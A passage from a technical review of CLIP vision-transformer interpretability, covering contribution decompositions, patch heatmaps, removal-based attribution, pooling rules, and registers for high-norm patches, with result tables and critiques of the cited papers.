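The earlier formula for the pooled score covered only the last layer, and one of its terms was the class token that entered that layer. But that incoming class token is the output of the layer before, so it splits in the same way, and so on down to the first layer. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use this to write the whole pooled embedding as a sum. Without the final normalization, it is

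$$p=P z_0+\sum_{l,h,i}P\,a_i^{l,h}\,V^{l,h}x_i^{l}+\sum_l P\,m^l$$

Here $P$ is CLIP's output projection, $z_0$ is the class token's learned starting vector, and $m^l$ is what the feed-forward network of layer $l$ adds to the class token. In the middle sum, $x_i^l$ is the token at position $i$ as it enters the attention step of layer $l$, and $a_i^{l,h}$ is the class token's attention weight on it in head $h$.

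ViT-B/16 has 12 layers of 12 heads and 197 tokens at its standard image size, so the middle sum has 28,368 terms. Each term is a vector in the space that images share with text, and its dot product with a concept direction is the amount it adds to the concept's score. Summing these amounts over layers and heads gives one number per patch, which makes a heatmap, while summing them over patches gives one number per head.

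The final normalization complicates the sum. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the class token's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each coordinate:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z)=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\odot z+\Big(\beta-\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This isn't linear, because $\sigma$ depends on all the terms. Gandelsman and colleagues run the network, record $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the image, and then treat them as constants. The factor $\gamma/\sigma$ multiplies every term, and they divide the part in brackets equally among the attention terms. The sum is then exact for that image. Every patch gets the same share of the bracketed part, so it doesn't affect which patch scores highest for a concept, though it can affect which class scores highest at a patch. The equal split is a convention, and subtracting each term's own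 mean instead would give the same total but possibly a different map.

The heatmap leaves out $z_0$, the feed-forward terms and the class token's attention to itself. To see how much the last two matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images and measured how often CLIP still chose the right class name:

| Replaced by its average | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
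|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.22 | 75.25 | 77.95 |
| Class token's attention to itself | 69.37 | 74.38 | 76.89 |
| All feed-forward terms | 67.04 | 74.12 | 76.30 |
| Both | 67.32 | 73.87 | 76.29 |

Neither matters much, and averaging the attention terms of all layers except the last four also made little difference. Most of what distinguishes one image from another therefore reaches the pooled embedding through patches in the last four layers.

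The table also partly tests CLIP Surgery's claim that feed-forward layers push features towards the wrong labels. Replacing these layers' output with an average lowers accuracy by 1 to 3 points, whereas it should raise accuracy if the layers pushed each image in its own wrong direction. The test can't rule out a push that is the same for every image, because the average would still contain it.

Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average map over all ImageNet class names from each class's map, much as CLIP Surgery does. They tested the maps on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, using a cut-off to divide each map into foreground and background. The mIoU was 54.5, compared with 47.5 for the best older explanation method and 43.8 for attention weights alone. Attention weights don't depend on the class name, so much of the score comes from finding the main object in photographs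 that usually have only one.

These terms count only direct effects. If layer 9 moves information about the lawn into a patch on the dog, and the class token attends to that patch in layer 12, the map attributes that information to the dog patch. What a patch adds to the class token in layer 9 also becomes part of the class token's query in layer 10, where it may redirect attention to other patches. The map attributes the resulting change entirely to those other patches.

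### Contributions on COCO

In TraceCLIP, Liu and colleagues use the terms from one layer at a time. The contribution of patch $i$ in layer $l$ is

$$C_i^l=\sum_h P\,a_i^{l,h}\,V^{l,h}x_i^l$$

The published formula leaves out the final normalization, including its learned scale, so the contributions don't add up exactly to the layer's part of the pooled embedding.

Liu and colleagues tested the contributions on COCO's validation images. They measured pointing accuracy, the In–Out Gap and region accuracy, which is how often the average patch vector in a labelled box is closest to the right category name. The value features in the table are last-layer values without attention weights.

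| Patch vectors | B/16: region (%) | B/16: pointing (%) | B/16: gap | L/14: region (%) | L/14: pointing (%) | L/14: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch tokens | 11.3 | 19.9 | −0.042 | 8.7 | 14.0 | −0.048 |
| Value features | 8.4 | 21.8 | 0.000 | 7.4 | 26.4 | 0.005 |
| Contributions, fourth-last layer | 7.9 | 38.4 | 0.021 | 35.8 | 60.8 | 0.188 |
| Contributions, third-last layer | 25.5 | 60.9 | 0.132 | 32.9 | 60.9 | 0.180 |
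| Contributions, second-last layer | 37.0 | 62.7 | 0.215 | 42.8 | 64.9 | 0.257 |
| Contributions, last layer | 43.1 | 65.7 | 0.275 | 47.1 | 68.9 | 0.287 |

In both encoders, the final patch tokens give inverted maps, but the terms that add up to the pooled embedding are higher on the object. These real encoders behave like the two-patch example. CLIP's score for "dog" comes mainly from the dog, while its raw map favors the lawn. The larger encoder also does better than the smaller one here, although it does worse with most segmentation methods. The problem with its patch tokens doesn't seem to affect what the class token collects from them.

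Region accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because many boxes contain the photograph's main subject, and a single vector for the whole image would often name them correctly. Liu and colleagues don't report that baseline. Pointing accuracy requires locating the object, but it has a similar weakness. The class token tends to attend to prominent objects, so a map of its attention weights alone, with no text involved, might also score well above 20%.

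### Where the last layer loses the object

Liu and colleagues also followed the patch tokens of ViT-B/16 through the last layer, applying the same three tests after each step:

| Stage | Region (%) | Pointing (%) | In–Out Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the layer | 5.2 | 15.7 | −0.013 |
| Attention output | 35.7 | 48.9 | 0.091 |
| Attention output plus residual | 15.1 | 19.2 | −0.043 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.4 | 26.2 | 0.002 |
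| Final patch tokens | 11.3 | 19.9 | −0.042 |
| Final tokens, feed-forward output averaged over patches | 10.6 | 18.1 | −0.046 |

Nearly all the damage occurs at the residual step, before the feed-forward network runs. In ViT-L/14, the gap falls from 0.111 to −0.048 at this step and stays there.

To isolate the feed-forward network's effect on individual patches, Liu and colleagues gave every patch the same feed-forward update, the average over the image (last row). Region accuracy was 10.6%, slightly below the 11.3% of the unmodified layer. It should have returned to about 15.1% if differences between the patches' updates were causing the errors. So the part of the update that varies between patches helps a little, and the small loss after the residual step must come from the part that all patches share. Like the shared channels in the residual content, a shared update can reduce region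 accuracy without much effect on where a map peaks.

This counts against the feed-forward explanation only for the last layer. The residual connection carries everything that the first eleven layers added to a patch, including the outputs of their feed-forward networks. If one of those networks added the harmful content, it would appear in this experiment as a contribution from the residual connection. The experiment does establish when the damage to the map happens.

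### Why unweighted values segment just as well

The value features point at the object in only 21.8% of cases, against 65.7% for last-layer contributions. One would expect them to segment much worse too. But on ViT-B/16, averaged over the five datasets without a background class, values score 26.3 mIoU and contributions 25.6. (Contributions from the second-last and third-last layers score 20.4 and 16.5, and final patch tokens 11.9.)

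The two tests make different comparisons. Segmentation compares classes at one patch, whereas pointing compares patches for one class. With a single attention head, a contribution is just the patch's value multiplied by a positive weight. This multiplies the patch's score for every class by the same number, so the winning class stays the same, but it can completely change which patch wins. In this made-up example, the class token gives a dog patch a weight of 0.7 and a lawn patch a weight of 0.1:

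| | Dog patch | Lawn patch |
|---|---|---|
| Value score for "dog" | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Value score for "grass" | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Contribution to "dog" | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Contribution to "grass" | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Both versions label the dog patch "dog" and the lawn patch "grass", so both segment perfectly. The value map for "dog" peaks on the lawn, while the contribution map for "dog" correctly peaks on the dog. But the contribution map for "grass" also peaks on the dog, because the class token attends mostly to the dog and every contribution map is bright where the class token attends. COCO's box categories are all objects, so the pointing test couldn't reveal this problem. Subtracting the average over the two classes at each patch fixes the "grass" map, which then has values of −0.105 on the dog and 0.015 on the lawn. The problem is a good reason for the subtraction that Gandelsman and colleagues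 apply to their maps.

In a real layer, each head has its own weights, so a contribution can also change the balance between heads within a patch, and so change the winning class. The nearly equal segmentation scores suggest that this doesn't help much on average, but it may matter for pointing. Liu and colleagues define the region score as a cosine but don't say whether the pointing test also scales each patch vector to length one. If it does, a patch's overall weight cancels out, and the whole improvement in pointing must come from the balance between heads.

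This explanation doesn't cover region accuracy, which also compares classes, and where the values get 8.4% and the contributions 43.1%. Part of the difference could come from averaging over the box, since contributions give more influence to the patches that the class token attends to. If the other patches have misleading values, they would make a plain average over the box less accurate. But those patches would also be mislabeled in a segmentation, and the values do comparatively well there. They are worse than final patch tokens at naming boxes (8.4% against 11.3%) but more than twice as good at segmentation (26.3 against 11.9).

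The experiments differ in ways that could matter. COCO has many small boxes, each covering few patches, while mIoU counts pixels. The segmentation system works on overlapping windows of 448 pixels. It also applies the attention layer's output projection and the final normalization to its features, whereas the description of the COCO test mentions only merging the heads and projecting into the text space. If the COCO test skipped the output projection, the value features were in the wrong coordinates and their low scores mean little. Running the same value features through both tests would settle this. Until then, the 21.8% is poor evidence that value features are bad at locating objects.

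### The affinity gate

Used directly for segmentation, contributions score 25.6, no better than MaskCLIP's values. Liu and colleagues therefore use them only to decide which patches to average over. They start from ClearCLIP's query-query weights and weaken the links that cross a likely boundary, because these weights can link patches that look alike but belong to different things.

First, each patch gets a provisional label, the class to which its contribution is most similar, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Neighbouring patches on the grid are then connected by steps of cost

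$$1+\beta\,m_{ij}\min(P_i,P_j)$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, $P_i$ is the confidence at patch $i$, and $\beta$ is 1. Crossing a boundary between two fully confident labels thus costs 2 instead of 1. If $D_{ij}$ is the cost of the cheapest path between two patches, the gate and the new attention weights are

$$G_{ij}\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{D_{ij}^2}{2\rho^2}\Big),\qquad \tilde A_{ij}\propto A_{ij}\,G_{ij}^{1.5}$$

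where $A_{ij}$ is the query-query weight and $\rho$ sets the range of the gate. (The full formula also adds tiny constants to avoid multiplying by zero.) TraceCLIP uses the new weights to average the last layer's values, without the residual connection or feed-forward network.

| Weights used to average the values (ViT-B/16) | Average mIoU |
|---|---|
| None | 26.3 |
| Gate only | 30.1 |
| Query-query only | 37.5 |
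| Query-query and gate | 39.8 |

The gate adds 2.3 points, but this gain may not come from the contributions. If every patch had the same label, each step would count as 1 and the gate would only favor nearby patches, much like the Gaussian kernel in NACLIP. NACLIP averages 38.2 without using contributions. Cityscapes, where NACLIP gained most, also accounts for about 60% of TraceCLIP's improvement over ClearCLIP's published scores, with its score rising from 30.0 to 37.0. The paper's ablation doesn't include setting $\beta$ to zero, which would show how much the labels add beyond closeness.

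For ViT-L/14, Liu and colleagues report an average of 39.0, which they describe as 4.5 points above the best earlier training-free method. Their table has no NACLIP score for that encoder, however, and NACLIP reaches 36.2, which reduces the lead to 2.8. LHT-CLIP's repairs do better than both. Added to ClearCLIP, they average 42.7 over eight benchmarks, while TraceCLIP's eight ViT-L/14 scores average 38.8. (The benchmarks are probably the same, because ClearCLIP averages 34.9 in both papers.)

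### CHILI: evidence of a concept and hints of it

A large contribution from a patch on the right object doesn't mean that the patch shows the concept. A patch on a bird's head might raise the score for "tail" because birds usually have tails. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether CLIP's scores distinguish concepts that are visible from concepts that are only typical of the object. Concept bottleneck models classify an image from a list of concept scores, so their explanations would be misleading if a score reflected only the class.

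The test compares three sets of images for each concept: images of a class that usually has the concept, where it is visible; images of the same class where it is not visible; and images of a class that never has it. The failure rate is how often the second set has a higher average score than the first.

| Dataset | Visible | Not visible, same class | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
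| MonumAI (parts of buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB (parts of birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet (parts of objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

Random guessing would fail half the time, so CLIP's scores for these concepts depend mostly on the class and hardly at all on whether the part is visible. The comparison is slightly biased against CLIP, because images that don't show a part are more often close-ups, and Kazmierczak and colleagues say close-ups tend to score higher.

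Their method, CHILI, tries to separate the two kinds of evidence within the contributions. It computes a contribution map for every head in every layer and passes each map through a median filter, which replaces each patch's score with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. This removes isolated spikes, most of which they attribute to high-norm patches. Each head then gets a weight according to how well its filtered map overlaps with the true outlines of concepts in labelled training images:

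$$w_{l,h}=\mathbb E\big[1-e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}_{l,h}}\big]$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight rises with overlap. CHILI counts a fraction $w_{l,h}$ of the head's filtered map as evidence of the object and the rest as context.

Work by Gandelsman and colleagues gives some independent support for treating heads differently. They searched a pool of short descriptions for those that best explained each head's output, and found heads that specialize in colours, shapes, counting or places. They then replaced the output of the place-related heads with its average and tested ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, compared with 57.7% in the best of five attempts at removing ten random heads.

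But CHILI gives each head one weight for the whole image, whereas object and context differ by location. If a head has a weight of 0.7, then 70% of its score on the lawn still counts as evidence of the dog, so the gains are modest. On ImageNet, Kazmierczak and colleagues measured an mIoU for whole objects of 57.1 with the unweighted contribution map and 60.2 with CHILI. For parts of objects, it rose from 46.2 to 47.7. Even these gains aren't a like-for-like comparison, because CHILI learned from labelled outlines and the unweighted map did not.

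Detecting whether a part is visible remained difficult. The measure is the chance that a random image with the part scores higher than a random image of the same class without it, so guessing gives 0.5. CHILI raised it from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. Using only the object evidence in a concept bottleneck model lowered classification accuracy by less than one point on each dataset. Kazmierczak and colleagues consider this a small loss in return for better explanations. A small loss is also what we would expect if most of the class information that had leaked into the concept scores was still there.

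### Removing patches instead

Another way to find out what CLIP used is to hide part of the image and measure the change in the pooled score. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) does this with a method called Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). CCI groups an image's patches into seven clusters with similar embeddings. For each cluster, it sets the patches' attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that they get zero weight, and recomputes the cosine similarity between the pooled embedding and the text. Every patch in the cluster gets the same score, which is the drop in similarity divided by the sum of the drops for all clusters.

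CCI uses the concept direction only in the pooled space, the space it comes from, and never compares a patch with the text. This avoids the coordinate mismatch that causes many problems with the raw map. CCI uses patch tokens only to form groups.

As the two-patch example showed, a patch's contribution doesn't predict the effect of removing it. For a single attention head, a formula relates the two. Let $v_i$ be the value score of patch $i$ and $s=\sum_i a_i v_i$ the pooled score. If we remove a group of patches with total weight $a_K$ and weighted average value score $\bar v_K$, the softmax spreads their weight over the remaining patches in proportion, and the pooled score drops by

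$$s-s'=\frac{a_K}{1-a_K}\,(\bar v_K-s)$$

The group's contribution is $a_K\bar v_K$, which is positive if the group's value score is above zero. But removing the group lowers the pooled score only if its value score is above the pooled score. Suppose an image has two dog patches, each with a value score of 1 and a weight of 0.4, and a lawn patch with a value score of 0 and a weight of 0.2. The pooled score is 0.8.

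| Patches removed | Their contribution | Drop in the pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| One dog patch | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Both dog patches | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lawn patch | 0 | −0.2 |

Removing one of the two dog patches has little effect, because the other takes over much of its weight. Testing patches one at a time would therefore make both look unimportant. Clustering avoids this if both patches end up in the same cluster, so the result depends on the grouping, although the choice between three and ten clusters made little difference in CCI's tests with ViT-B/16. Contributions add up however the patches are grouped, but they describe only the computation that took place, so we can't use them to infer what CLIP would have done without the dog.

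Removal can also capture indirect effects if it happens early enough. If a patch is hidden from the first layer onwards, no other patch can pass on its content. The preprint of CCI describes masking in every layer and head, while the supplement to the 2026 conference version of *Concept Regions Matter* describes masking only in the last layer. By then, the other patches and the class token have already absorbed much of what the hidden patches contained. With last-layer masking, the formula above applies to each head, and apart from the last feed-forward step and the normalization, the drop depends only on quantities that already appear in the last layer's contributions.

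### Masking as a test of heatmaps

Agarwal and colleagues also used removal to judge other methods. In the deletion test, they ranked an image's pixels by the heatmap and replaced the highest-ranked ones with random noise, about 0.5% of the image at a time, until roughly half was gone. A map that finds what CLIP relies on should make accuracy fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank canvas and reveals the highest-ranked pixels first, so accuracy should rise quickly. These are the average accuracies over all steps for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, with maps made for the correct class:

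| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 |
| Grad-ECLIP (gradient-based) | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 |

CLIP Surgery segments much better than MaskCLIP but does worse in the deletion test. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test on COCO, using CLIP to find the image that matches a caption, CLIP Surgery did slightly worse than attention weights alone (0.179 against 0.171, where lower is better). This fits the earlier car example. If averaging spreads the score evenly over the car, the decisive wheel may remain after many rounds of deletion. An even map of the whole car is useful for insertion, and CLIP Surgery beats MaskCLIP in the insertion test on ImageNet.

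CCI has an advantage in these tests because it chooses regions by the effect of removing them. It also marks large connected regions, which can help in the deletion test. Noise over a whole dog makes it unrecognizable, but the same amount of noise in scattered specks may not, so a speckled map can score worse even if its specks are in the right places. The tables don't include contribution maps, so we don't know how they would score.

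The one direct comparison between CCI and contribution maps uses Waterbirds. On images that CLIP misclassified, the average map value on the background was 0.164 for CCI and 0.042 for the contribution maps of Gandelsman and colleagues, which highlighted mostly the bird. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* presents this as evidence that CCI is better at exposing reliance on the background. The experiment with place-related heads makes it plausible that the background caused many of these errors, and the contribution maps could miss that if patches on the bird had absorbed information about the water in earlier layers. But a higher background value isn't necessarily more accurate, since CCI gives every patch in a cluster the same score and can spread importance well beyond the patches that affected the prediction. And if CCI masks only the last layer, it can't detect absorbed information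 any better than contribution maps can.

CCI also helps test whether CLIP relies on the background as much as its inverted raw maps suggest. Agarwal and colleagues made CCI maps for the class that CLIP wrongly predicted and checked whether they overlapped more with the foreground or the background. Only 9.1% of the errors on ImageNet were background-driven by this measure, while 46.6% were confusions between classes that look alike, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang. On edited images with unusual backgrounds, the background-driven share for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was 15.6%, and it rose to 33.9% when the object was also made much smaller. So CLIP does sometimes depend on the background, but far less consistently than its raw maps highlight it. These figures cover only errors, and a background can also lead to the right answer. In one photograph that CLIP correctly labelled "water ouzel", the CCI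 map highlights the water around the bird.

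## Registers and new pooling: retraining encoders so that patches stay local

Most of the methods so far leave OpenAI's CLIP weights unchanged. They show that a frozen encoder contains the dog's location, but they don't explain why training produces final patch tokens whose raw map shows that location incorrectly. Testing whether something in training causes this requires retraining the encoder without it.

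### Max pooling in CLIPpy

In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2023) trained CLIPpy, a variant of CLIP that pools by taking the highest value of each channel over the patches. They trained the whole network, unlike ECLIP, which used the same pooling with an object mask but kept the encoder frozen.

The rule changes which patches learn from a caption. Suppose the caption mentions a dog, so training raises the pooled score $w\cdot p$. The push on channel $k$ of the patch at position $i$ is the gradient of that score:

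$$\frac{\partial (w\cdot p)}{\partial x_{ik}}=\frac{w_k}{N}\ \ \text{(average)},\qquad \frac{\partial (w\cdot p)}{\partial x_{ik}}=\begin{cases}w_k & \text{if patch } i \text{ is highest in channel } k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\ \ \text{(maximum)}$$

Average pooling pushes lawn patches and dog patches equally towards the word "dog". Max pooling pushes a patch only in the channels where that patch has the highest value. The dog is the only thing that recurs across many photographs of dogs on lawns, beaches and sofas, so Ranasinghe and colleagues hypothesize that the easiest way to match the word is for the dog's patches to have the highest values.

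With max pooling, different patches can supply the maximum in different channels, so the update can go to several locations, not just the single one they describe. If two patches are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the pooled vector is (1, 1). Its cosine with the text direction (1, 1) is 1, although each patch has a cosine of only 0.71. Max pooling therefore encourages individual patches to match the text but doesn't guarantee that any will.

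After training on 12 million captioned images, CLIPpy had an mIoU of 50.8 on Pascal VOC, compared with 17.5 for a CLIP model trained on the same images. But CLIPpy also started from pretrained weights (DINO for images and Sentence-T5, a sentence encoder, for text), while the CLIP model started from random ones. The ablations help to separate the two changes:

| Starting weights | Pooling | VOC mIoU |
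|---|---|---|
| Random | Class token | 17.5 |
| Random | Maximum | 23.5 |
| Pretrained | Class token | 4.0 |
| Pretrained | Average | 11.6 |
| Pretrained | Maximum | 50.8 |

Max pooling raises mIoU over the class token by 6 points when the encoders start from random weights and by almost 47 when they start from pretrained ones. Pretrained weights improve the max-pooling version but make the class-token version worse. Starting the image encoder from ImageNet classification weights instead of DINO weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 42.3% to 53.3%, but mIoU was only 22.5.

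The average-pooling row shows that patch scores can account exactly for the pooled score and still give a poor segmentation. Bolei Zhou and colleagues got good maps from average pooling, but their network was convolutional. In a transformer, attention can copy information about the dog into the lawn's patches, and with average pooling a copy raises the pooled score as much as the original does.

Ranasinghe and colleagues also clustered the patch vectors without text and compared the clusters with the true regions. The overlap was 47.5 with max pooling and 40.4 with the class token, a much smaller gap than that between 50.8 and 4.0. The class-token model still groups its patches fairly well, so its main weakness is matching them to the text.

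Max pooling lowers recognition accuracy somewhat. With the same pretrained weights, ImageNet accuracy was 46.0% with the class token and 42.3% with max pooling, though the gap shrank to 1.2 points with training on 134 million pairs. Max pooling also seems to change what the pooled score depends on. On Waterbirds, the paper's own CLIP model recognized 80.2% of waterbirds on water but 48.1% on land, while CLIPpy recognized 76.9% and 74.9%. CLIPpy's maps therefore describe a different model and can't show which parts of an image the original CLIP used.

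### A second test of pooling

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) compares pooling rules by training OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. The paper's own rule, LazyStrike, chooses a set of patches for each channel and averages only those.

| Pooling | ImageNet accuracy | VOC mIoU | COCO mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.8 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3 | 13.5 | 4.8 |
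| Maximum | 53.1 | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| LazyStrike, 1 patch per channel | 53.5 | 72.7 | 13.5 |
| LazyStrike, 98 patches per channel | 56.2 | 75.9 | 18.0 |

Max pooling gains 61 points on VOC here, ten times its gain in CLIPpy's random-weight comparison. The two experiments differ in training data and evaluation, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the effect's size, but max pooling helped in both.

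To choose patches, LazyStrike smooths each patch vector along its channels and divides the smoothed value by its distance from the original value. Shi and colleagues expect object patches to vary less from channel to channel than background patches. The ratio is an odd measure, because the order of channels is arbitrary before training. It also grows with the value itself, which makes the rule resemble max pooling, and with one patch per channel the two perform almost the same. The successful rules all leave some patches out of each channel, and LazyStrike with 98 patches does this without losing accuracy.

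Shi and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary pooling to "lazy aggregation", in which the class token represents the image through background patches. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, they ranked patches by similarity to the class token and deleted them from the input image. The most similar patches were mostly background, and deleting more than half of all patches, most similar first, didn't reduce accuracy. Deleting the least similar patches reduced it sharply.

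This is good evidence that similarity to the class token is a poor guide to what the model needs. It fits less well with the idea that the class token draws on the background, since deleting the background should then have done harm. TraceCLIP also found that CLIP's pooled score comes mainly from patches on the object. Background patches probably resemble the class token because attention gave both content from the object. If so, limiting attention to small windows should improve localization. In a smaller model trained on labels, it raised pointing accuracy from 50.1% to 59.8%, though classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

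### High-norm patches and registers

Some background patches lose almost all of their own content. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few patch vectors in DINOv2 are about ten times as long as the rest. In the largest model, 2.37% had a norm above 150, while most were below 100. These high-norm patches appear around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. The three largest of six DINOv2 sizes had them, as did OpenCLIP even at base size, but the original DINO had none.

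They tend to appear where a patch looks almost the same as its neighbours, as in a plain wall or sky, and more often near the image's border. To find out what they hold, Darcet and colleagues fitted linear models to single tokens from DINOv2:

| Test | Normal patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Reconstruct its pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
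| Recognize the aircraft model (accuracy) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Recognize the car model (accuracy) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Recognize the ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

A classifier can thus identify an aircraft from one patch of empty sky more than four times as often as from a normal patch, even though the sky patch contains less information about the sky itself. The difference on ImageNet is oddly small. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large networks learn to store global information in redundant patches. A concept heatmap could then light up on the sky because the sky's token summarizes the whole picture.

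Their remedy is to give the network somewhere else to store this information. They add a few learned register tokens to the input, train as usual, and discard the registers at the output. The high-norm patches disappeared from all the models they trained this way, but the benefits were uneven:

| Test | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with registers | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP with registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation with a linear probe (ADE20K mIoU) | 46.6 | 47.9 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
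| Object discovery (VOC 2007, % of images) | 35.3 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 37.1 |

Object discovery here means finding a box around an object by comparing patches with one another, without labels or text. With registers, DINOv2 improved by 20 points and OpenCLIP got slightly worse. Darcet and colleagues suggest this is because they ran the OpenCLIP search on value vectors, which looked clean even without registers, as if the value projection filtered out the high-norm content. OpenCLIP's keys and queries did show bright spots in the background.

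This may partly explain why MaskCLIP, which scores values, works as well as it does. It also agrees with an observation in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) that artifacts remain common in the heatmaps of SCLIP and NACLIP, which compare queries or keys, but are less common in MaskCLIP's.

High-norm patches are too rare to invert a map by themselves. Suppose the background fills half the image and contains all the high-norm patches, which then make up about 5% of the background. On a map rescaled to run from 0 to 1, raising all their scores from 0 to 1 would increase the mean background score by only 0.05, whereas the contrast of CLIP's raw maps was around −0.2.

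Shi and colleagues found that registers lowered OpenCLIP's pointing accuracy from 39.8% to 37.6%, using the class token as the direction instead of a text embedding. Accuracy fell even though high-norm patches could do more damage to this measure, which depends on a single patch. Registers leave the other patches almost unchanged. In Darcet and colleagues' tests, a linear model could predict the position of a normal patch 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with them. Patches that used to draw content from a high-norm patch can also draw it from a register instead, so an indirect influence would survive.

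### Registers without retraining

A model trained with registers may differ from one trained without them for reasons other than the registers, including chance. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a register to a finished model in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, they traced the high norms to the feed-forward network of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the affected positions. They appended an extra token of zeros, copied each such neuron's highest activation to it, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm then appeared on the extra token and not on any patch.

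The network depends on this content. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons without providing an extra token, OpenCLIP's ImageNet performance dropped by about 20%.

With the extra token, DINOv2's object discovery on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. OpenCLIP's barely changed, from 30.8% to 30.9%, so retraining doesn't explain its failure to benefit. OpenCLIP's attention maps did overlap more with the main object, rising from 34.7 to 40.0, although their pixel accuracy fell slightly. But these maps don't use a concept direction, so the gain doesn't carry over to a map for a concept such as "dog".

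CLIP often misclassifies an object that has another object's name written on it. Such labels caused errors in 50.5% of Jiang and colleagues' test images. When they used the neurons to move the high norms onto the patches that contained the writing, the error rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the writing (7.6%). This is stronger evidence than the linear probes that a patch loses its local content when it becomes a high-norm patch.

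In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate sparse autoencoders on register tokens and on high-norm patches from layer 8 of DINOv2's small model. The register features mostly stood for high-level concepts, and the high-norm features for texture and background. Setting the five most active features to zero lowered the cosine similarity between the original and altered representations by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for high-norm patches.

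However, Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm patches at the small model size. Varma and colleagues selected the longest 2.37% of patch vectors, and a percentile cut-off produces "outliers" in any model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) also uses a percentile cut-off, at 2%. The high-norm patches in Varma and colleagues' study may just be ordinary background, which would explain both the texture features and the tiny effect.

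Removing the five least active features lowered the similarity by nearly as much, 47.05%, so the large effect of the registers isn't tied to particular concepts either. Varma and colleagues think the network tolerates the loss of one register but not two, and they support this by replacing registers with their averages one at a time. Alternatively, the autoencoder itself may cause the drop. Its reconstructions of the registers had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals, so the network received a poor copy whichever features they removed.

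### Separate weights for the class token

Registers take over one global task from the patches, but the patches still go through the same layers as the class token. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, suspected that this sharing limits the quality of the patch features. They measured the cosine similarity between the class token and every patch before and after each type of layer in DINOv2's ViT-L, averaging over 1,000 images and all the blocks.

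Attention mixes tokens, which makes the class token and the patches more alike. But the normalization just before attention lowers their similarity to about zero, or below zero in some models, while the patches stay similar to one another. Normalization can do this with the same weights for both token types because it rescales each channel by a learned factor, and the two types have their largest values in different channels.

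Marouani and colleagues infer that the network uses some of its capacity to keep class and patch tokens apart. They retrained DINOv2 with separate weights for the class token in some of the layers. The two types of token still interact through attention. The table gives linear-probe results averaged over three segmentation and three depth datasets.

| Separate weights in | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error | ImageNet accuracy |
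|---|---|---|---|
| No layers | 64.5 | 1.232 | 85.4 |
| Normalization layers | 65.6 | 1.178 | 85.1 |
| Query, key and value matrices of the first third | 64.7 | 1.211 | 85.4 |
| Both | 66.6 | 1.165 | 85.2 |

The best version has 8% more parameters and needs no more computation. Separate weights also help models that already have registers. On ADE20K, they raised the mIoU from 45.7 to 47.3 without registers and from 45.6 to 47.5 with them, so the separate weights must address something other than high-norm patches. The gains are less consistent at other model sizes, and the base model improved by only 0.2 points on ADE20K.

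Marouani and colleagues also tried separating the class token from the patches completely until the last two layers, as in the older CaiT design, and the ADE20K score fell from 45.7 to 43.5. The patches seem to benefit from the class token's presence in earlier layers, as long as it has some weights of its own.

None of this tests a pooled concept direction. A linear probe learns from labelled patches, so it can adapt to their coordinates in a way that a direction learned on class tokens can't. Separate normalization also lowers the similarity between the class token and the patches, so it may make such a direction work worse on patches even though the patches themselves are better.

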